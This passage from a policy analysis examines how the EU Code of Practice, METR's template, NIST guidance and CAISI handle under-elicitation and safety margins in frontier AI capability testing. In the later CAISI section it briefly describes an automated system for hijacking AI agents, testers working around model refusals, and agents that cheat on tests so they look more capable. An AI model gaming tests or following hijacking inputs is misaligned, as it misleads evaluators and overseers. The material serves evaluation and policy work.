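The template's margin covers the same sources of error as the Code's, including "potential under-elicitation of models, perhaps based on historical precedent". The template doesn't give a number for the margin either, but it is more useful than OpenAI's document because the surrounding commitments would help a developer work one out.

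Under METR's rule, testers should let an agent keep using tokens until its performance starts to level off or the run costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 at the rate Anthropic once assumed ($1,000 for eight hours). AISI's runs with 50 million tokens never cost more than $60, so testers following METR's rule could spend about 40 times as much if the model were still improving.

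METR also lists what a developer should tell its evaluators, including whether staff spent at least one full-time week eliciting complex agentic abilities and whether the model is much more capable with tools or settings the evaluators don't have. The developer should also say whether it would expect an outsider with a simple scaffold to match its own best results. If not, the evaluators' scores need a wider margin.

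The template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates on which the developer expects to pass its highest tier so far. The developer must also explain its assumptions. METR suggests lighter tests during development, after every doubling of effective compute and before giving the model new tools. OpenAI commits to much less in its public document, writing only that it "may from time to time" run such tests.

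METR's example of a cyber tier is measurable but already needs replacing. A model reaches the tier with a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. AISI has since estimated that frontier models can complete tasks of about 14 hours at a stricter 80% success rate.

Suppose a developer sets its next tier at a time horizon of 80 hours. Its current model reaches 20 hours in testing, and experience with earlier models suggests that a misuse actor could reach 1.5 times that, or 30 hours. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, the model's successors would reach the next tier in 9.4 months when forecasting from 20 hours, but in only 6.7 months when forecasting from 30. If the developer allowed for under-elicitation in its margin but not in its forecast, its safeguards would be ready almost three months late.

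### Missing or only unpublished

At most, the Code requires developers to publish summaries, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exemption for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI could therefore have given the AI Office a 20-point margin and a full set of forecasts without including either in its public summary. Mistral could have done the same with its framework.

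This explanation fits OpenAI's lack of tiers for harmful manipulation less well, because OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. As for the looser rule for updating Model Reports, OpenAI may have simplified the Code's wording for a public summary, or it may apply the looser rule in practice.

California's SB 53 may discourage developers from publishing more precise margins, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer published a 20-point margin and then released a model only 18 points below the threshold without the required safeguards, it could be breaking the law. A violation would be much harder to show if the developer had promised only an "appropriate" margin. A developer that combines its California and EU documents, as OpenAI has, therefore has a reason to give its figures only to the AI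 Office.

The Code doesn't require companies that haven't signed it to give the AI Office a Model Report, but the Office can still ask them for documents if the Act applies to their models.

Without revealing any company's secrets, the AI Office could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the range of margins that signatories have reported for each risk and the number of reports that gave no figure.

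## US government guidance from NIST and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops standards and measurement methods, gives US developers detailed but voluntary advice on testing frontier models. One NIST draft suggests that developers consider leaving a safety margin, without suggesting a size. NIST does not appear to have finished the document.

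A centre within NIST does most of this work. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and NIST records that the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that an executive order by President Trump has since renamed AI "super intelligence", changing the centre's initials to CAISSI.

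NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also works to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces binding rules.

### NIST AI 800-1: managing misuse risk

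The US document that deals most directly with under-elicitation is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote and numbered NIST AI 800-1. The first draft appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse by people, not models that act against their developers.

#### Forecasts from similar models

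NIST recommends that before developing a model, developers forecast its dangerous capabilities from "proxy models", models already in use that are likely to have similar abilities. It recommends giving priority to proxies that many people have used and studied.

This is good advice because outsiders have already had time to improve these models, though NIST doesn't give this reason. The models' record therefore includes some of the gains that a test before release would miss. Suppose a proxy scored 35% when its developer tested it, and outsiders later raised its score to 47%. A developer that expects its new model to score 10 points higher than the proxy would forecast 45% from the original test, but 57% from the later score. If the threshold is 60%, the second forecast is a much clearer warning that the new model could reach it.

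The developer should also estimate how uncertain the forecast is, based on how much the two models differ and how well people have tested the proxy. If the new model might need stronger safeguards, the developer should consider testing it more often during development and planning extra safeguards. Unlike the EU Code and METR's template, NIST doesn't ask for a date or a probability. It suggests comparing past risk assessments with what proxy models did, which could show whether a developer's earlier allowances were too small.

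#### Matching an attacker's resources

For tests before release, NIST tells evaluators to "maximize model performance" through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other methods. If an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, NIST says the evaluators should account for the difference when they interpret the results.

This guidance is less demanding than the EU Code's rule that testers must match misuse actors in elicitation, though it may be more realistic when the attacker is a state. But "account for" is vague and could mean anything from raising a score by 15 points to adding a sentence to a report.

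NIST is more specific about red teams, the groups that try to get past a model's safeguards. It recommends that developers compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can make its task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing the task into parts. A team with two weeks to imitate a six-month attack could then work on the hardest stages separately. This avoids guessing how many points to allow for the missing time, although a team that succeeds at each stage might still fail to combine them.

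The draft applies similar reasoning to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. If researchers give participants a few hours for a project that would take weeks, they should make the task smaller to match. They should also give participants time to learn how to prompt the model, because poor prompting would make it look less useful than it is.

NIST also recommends looking closely at the participants who improve most. If five of 100 participants improve by 60 points and the rest don't improve, the average gain is only 3 points, but an attacker may resemble one of those five.

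#### Elicitation and later gains

The appendix on cyberattacks has the most detailed advice on elicitation. Evaluators can use practice tasks to improve the scaffold, as in METR's protocol, and give the model the tools a human expert would use. If the model tries to use a tool that isn't installed, evaluators can install it before the next run.

The appendix also covers the cost of each run, which evaluators may budget according to what an attacker would pay for a particular kind of misuse. NIST distinguishes attackers who can try many times from those who need to succeed on the first attempt, so a budget that suits one scenario could be far too large or too small for another.

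NIST suggests that developers form "evidence-based hypotheses" about how much performance may improve after release and include them in the assessment. The allowance for these gains may need to be larger for a model that differs greatly from earlier ones, because existing scaffolds may not suit it. In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST similarly suggests forecasting how performance may improve as tools and scaffolds get better.

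This corresponds closely to the 7 points for later gains in the opening section's worked example, but NIST gives no method for choosing the number. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that evaluators can't reproduce all the experimentation that follows a release, and that better ways to estimate its effect "are still needed". AISI's later experiments with token budgets provide some evidence about this effect, but only for one kind of improvement.

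NIST also lets developers start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. A low score caused by poor elicitation could therefore end the investigation, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's rule for deep dives.

One protection against under-elicitation is to use a test much easier than the real misuse task, so that failing it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. However, NIST notes that these tests are often of limited use for chemical and biological risks, because the best models already match human experts on many of them.

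#### An optional margin

In its advice on whether and how to release a model, NIST says developers should "consider leaving a buffer" in case attackers learn to misuse or improve the model after release, or new ways around its safeguards emerge. The buffer should be larger when the risk is more severe or less certain. According to a glossary entry, it could also cover the extra time, resources and knowledge that attackers may have compared with a red team.

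NIST measures this margin in risk instead of capability, as the difference between the risk a developer measured before release and the risk the model poses in use. In practice, a developer would probably add an allowance to its measured risk and check whether the total was still acceptable.

Measuring the margin in terms of risk can change how large the margin needs to be. In a simplified example from the cyber appendix, a model automates work that takes 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker can then attempt 25% more attacks in the same period (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and NIST counts that 25% increase as the added risk.

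Now suppose someone builds a better scaffold that lets the model automate 40% of the work. The attacker can then attempt 67% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). The original testers underestimated the share of work the model could automate by a factor of 2 and the added risk by a factor of about 2.7, so a developer that doubled its estimate of the added risk as a safety margin would still have underestimated it.

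Real attacks are less predictable than this. NIST points out that each extra target may be harder to break into, which would reduce the effect, and that cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would increase it. A safety margin defined in terms of risk is therefore closer to what matters, but it requires estimating harm, which most developers avoid by setting thresholds on capability.

The recommendation is also easier to ignore than the EU Code's. NIST suggests that developers record why they judged the risk adequately managed, but it does not list the size of the margin among the things to document.

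NIST has no general rule-out standard either. For chemical and biological risks, it advises caution when test results conflict and recommends uplift studies large enough to rule out worrying effects. NIST says developers who can't manage a risk adequately should decide whether to change or delay the release, and they can use a delay to get a more reliable estimate. But developers decide how much risk they will tolerate.

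#### Unfinished, but not clearly abandoned

The second draft relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, NIST had opened its consultation on the draft five days earlier. The consultation closed in March.

NIST does not appear to have finalized the guidance or announced that it has dropped it. Its January 2026 draft on benchmarks still cites 800-1, but a March 2026 presentation on NIST's AI work does not mention 800-1. Developers can still use the advice, but a draft nearly two years old would be hard to describe as the US government's current position on safety margins.

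### NIST AI 800-2: running and reporting benchmarks

NIST's newer guidance concentrates on measurement. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers tests that a computer can run and score. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results.

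The intended readers include developers, outside testers and companies deciding which model to buy. A buyer may want scores that compare several models at the same cost, while someone assessing misuse wants a score that shows the most a determined attacker could get from one model.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation. Performance optimisation is the closest to elicitation, and it can conflict with the others. Giving every model the same scaffold and a small token budget makes a comparison cheap and fair, but the strongest model may then perform far below what it can achieve.

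The draft also notes that assessments of high-stakes risks may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. For misuse, the best performance usually matters more, because an attacker can often discard failed attempts.

#### What a score can support

The draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and document how they ran the test. An evaluator could claim that a model solved 42% of the tasks with a particular scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, but not that 42% is the most it can solve. Readers also need to know how many times the model refused and how the evaluator scored those refusals.

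Guidance like this doesn't need to include a safety margin. An evaluator can accurately report a score of 42% without deciding whether that is far enough below a 60% threshold. The developer or a regulator has to make that decision, and the evaluator's report should give them the evidence for it.

#### The case for repeated runs

The Princeton researchers want NIST to put much more emphasis on reliability, meaning whether a model performs consistently and fails safely. In more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. They ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, while NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

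Their main concern is that unreliable models will fail ordinary users, but repeated runs would also help evaluators find hidden capability. For example, two models could both average 40% when one always solves the same 40% of the tasks and the other has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Average score | Tasks solved in all five runs | Tasks solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
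| Consistent model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Inconsistent model | 40% | 1% | 92% |

A company automating its work would prefer the consistent model, but an attacker who could check the results and try again would prefer the inconsistent one, which solves about 92% of tasks within five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). An evaluator who reported only the average would miss this difference, and a margin of 20 or even 40 points would not cover it.

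The researchers also found that models can fail when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. They recommend testing several versions of each prompt, which would show how much a score depends on the wording. For elicitation, the evaluator should look at the best version's score as well as the average.

They support the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, the full records of what a model did. They want transcripts mainly for checking safety and compliance, but outsiders could also use them to find refusals, missing tools and other spurious failures. Transcripts would be more useful for this than the five samples per evaluation that the EU Code guarantees the AI Office.

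#### Later NIST documents

NIST does not appear to have finished 800-2. In July 2026, a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) still linked to the initial draft. The document also covers automated tests and includes guidance on running elicitation experiments.

A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method could help a developer justify the 5 points for sampling error in the worked example, but not the 8 points for a misuse actor's better elicitation.

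The centre's latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies. It appeared on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies could resolve some of the doubts about written biology tests, such as OpenAI's doubts about Astra's results, but they can be slow, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial.

### CAISI's tests and agreements

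CAISI also tests models itself. In the March presentation, NIST (2026) describes tests of general ability, tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and rapid assessments of leading Chinese models. CAISI chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. These agencies know far more than most developers about what real attackers can do, which could help testers decide which attackers' resources their tests need to match.

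CAISI's 2026 assessments included DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and, later, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both models are open-weight, so outsiders can keep improving them after CAISI's assessment, even once a successor is out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August.

One of the centre's systems shows how testers could measure this kind of gap. It automatically searches for ways to hijack an AI agent, keeping and improving the attacks that work best. NIST built it because ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist attackers who adapt. The system measures how much effort it takes to break a model, which is more informative than a pass or fail result. Evaluators could report dangerous capabilities in the same way, by showing how scores rise with more elicitation effort.

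CAISI has also studied agents that cheat on tests. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and an agent given more tools and attempts has more opportunities to cheat. More elicitation effort therefore does not always make a score more accurate, and evaluators have to check how the agent succeeded.

#### What developers have agreed to

CAISI's agreements with frontier developers give it privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its testers can try to get past a model's safeguards. Testers can therefore work around some refusals and retest a model when better techniques appear.

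NIST's summary of the agreements doesn't mention fine-tuning, helpful-only models, minimum testing periods or computing budgets. The full agreements may cover these points, but if they don't, the quality of elicitation depends on what each developer chooses to provide. A tester who has to trick a model into answering may get fewer and worse answers in the same time than one using a helpful-only version that never refuses.

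The agreements also provide for confidential sharing of results, so that developers can improve their safeguards and both sides can develop better tests. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to give access, but it also means the public might never learn if CAISI found that a developer had badly under-elicited its model. NIST's summary includes no commitment by developers to widen their margins or delay a release in response to what CAISI finds.

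### State laws

State laws impose the binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law sets a standard for elicitation or a minimum safety margin. But SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, which could give NIST guidance more influence once it is finished.
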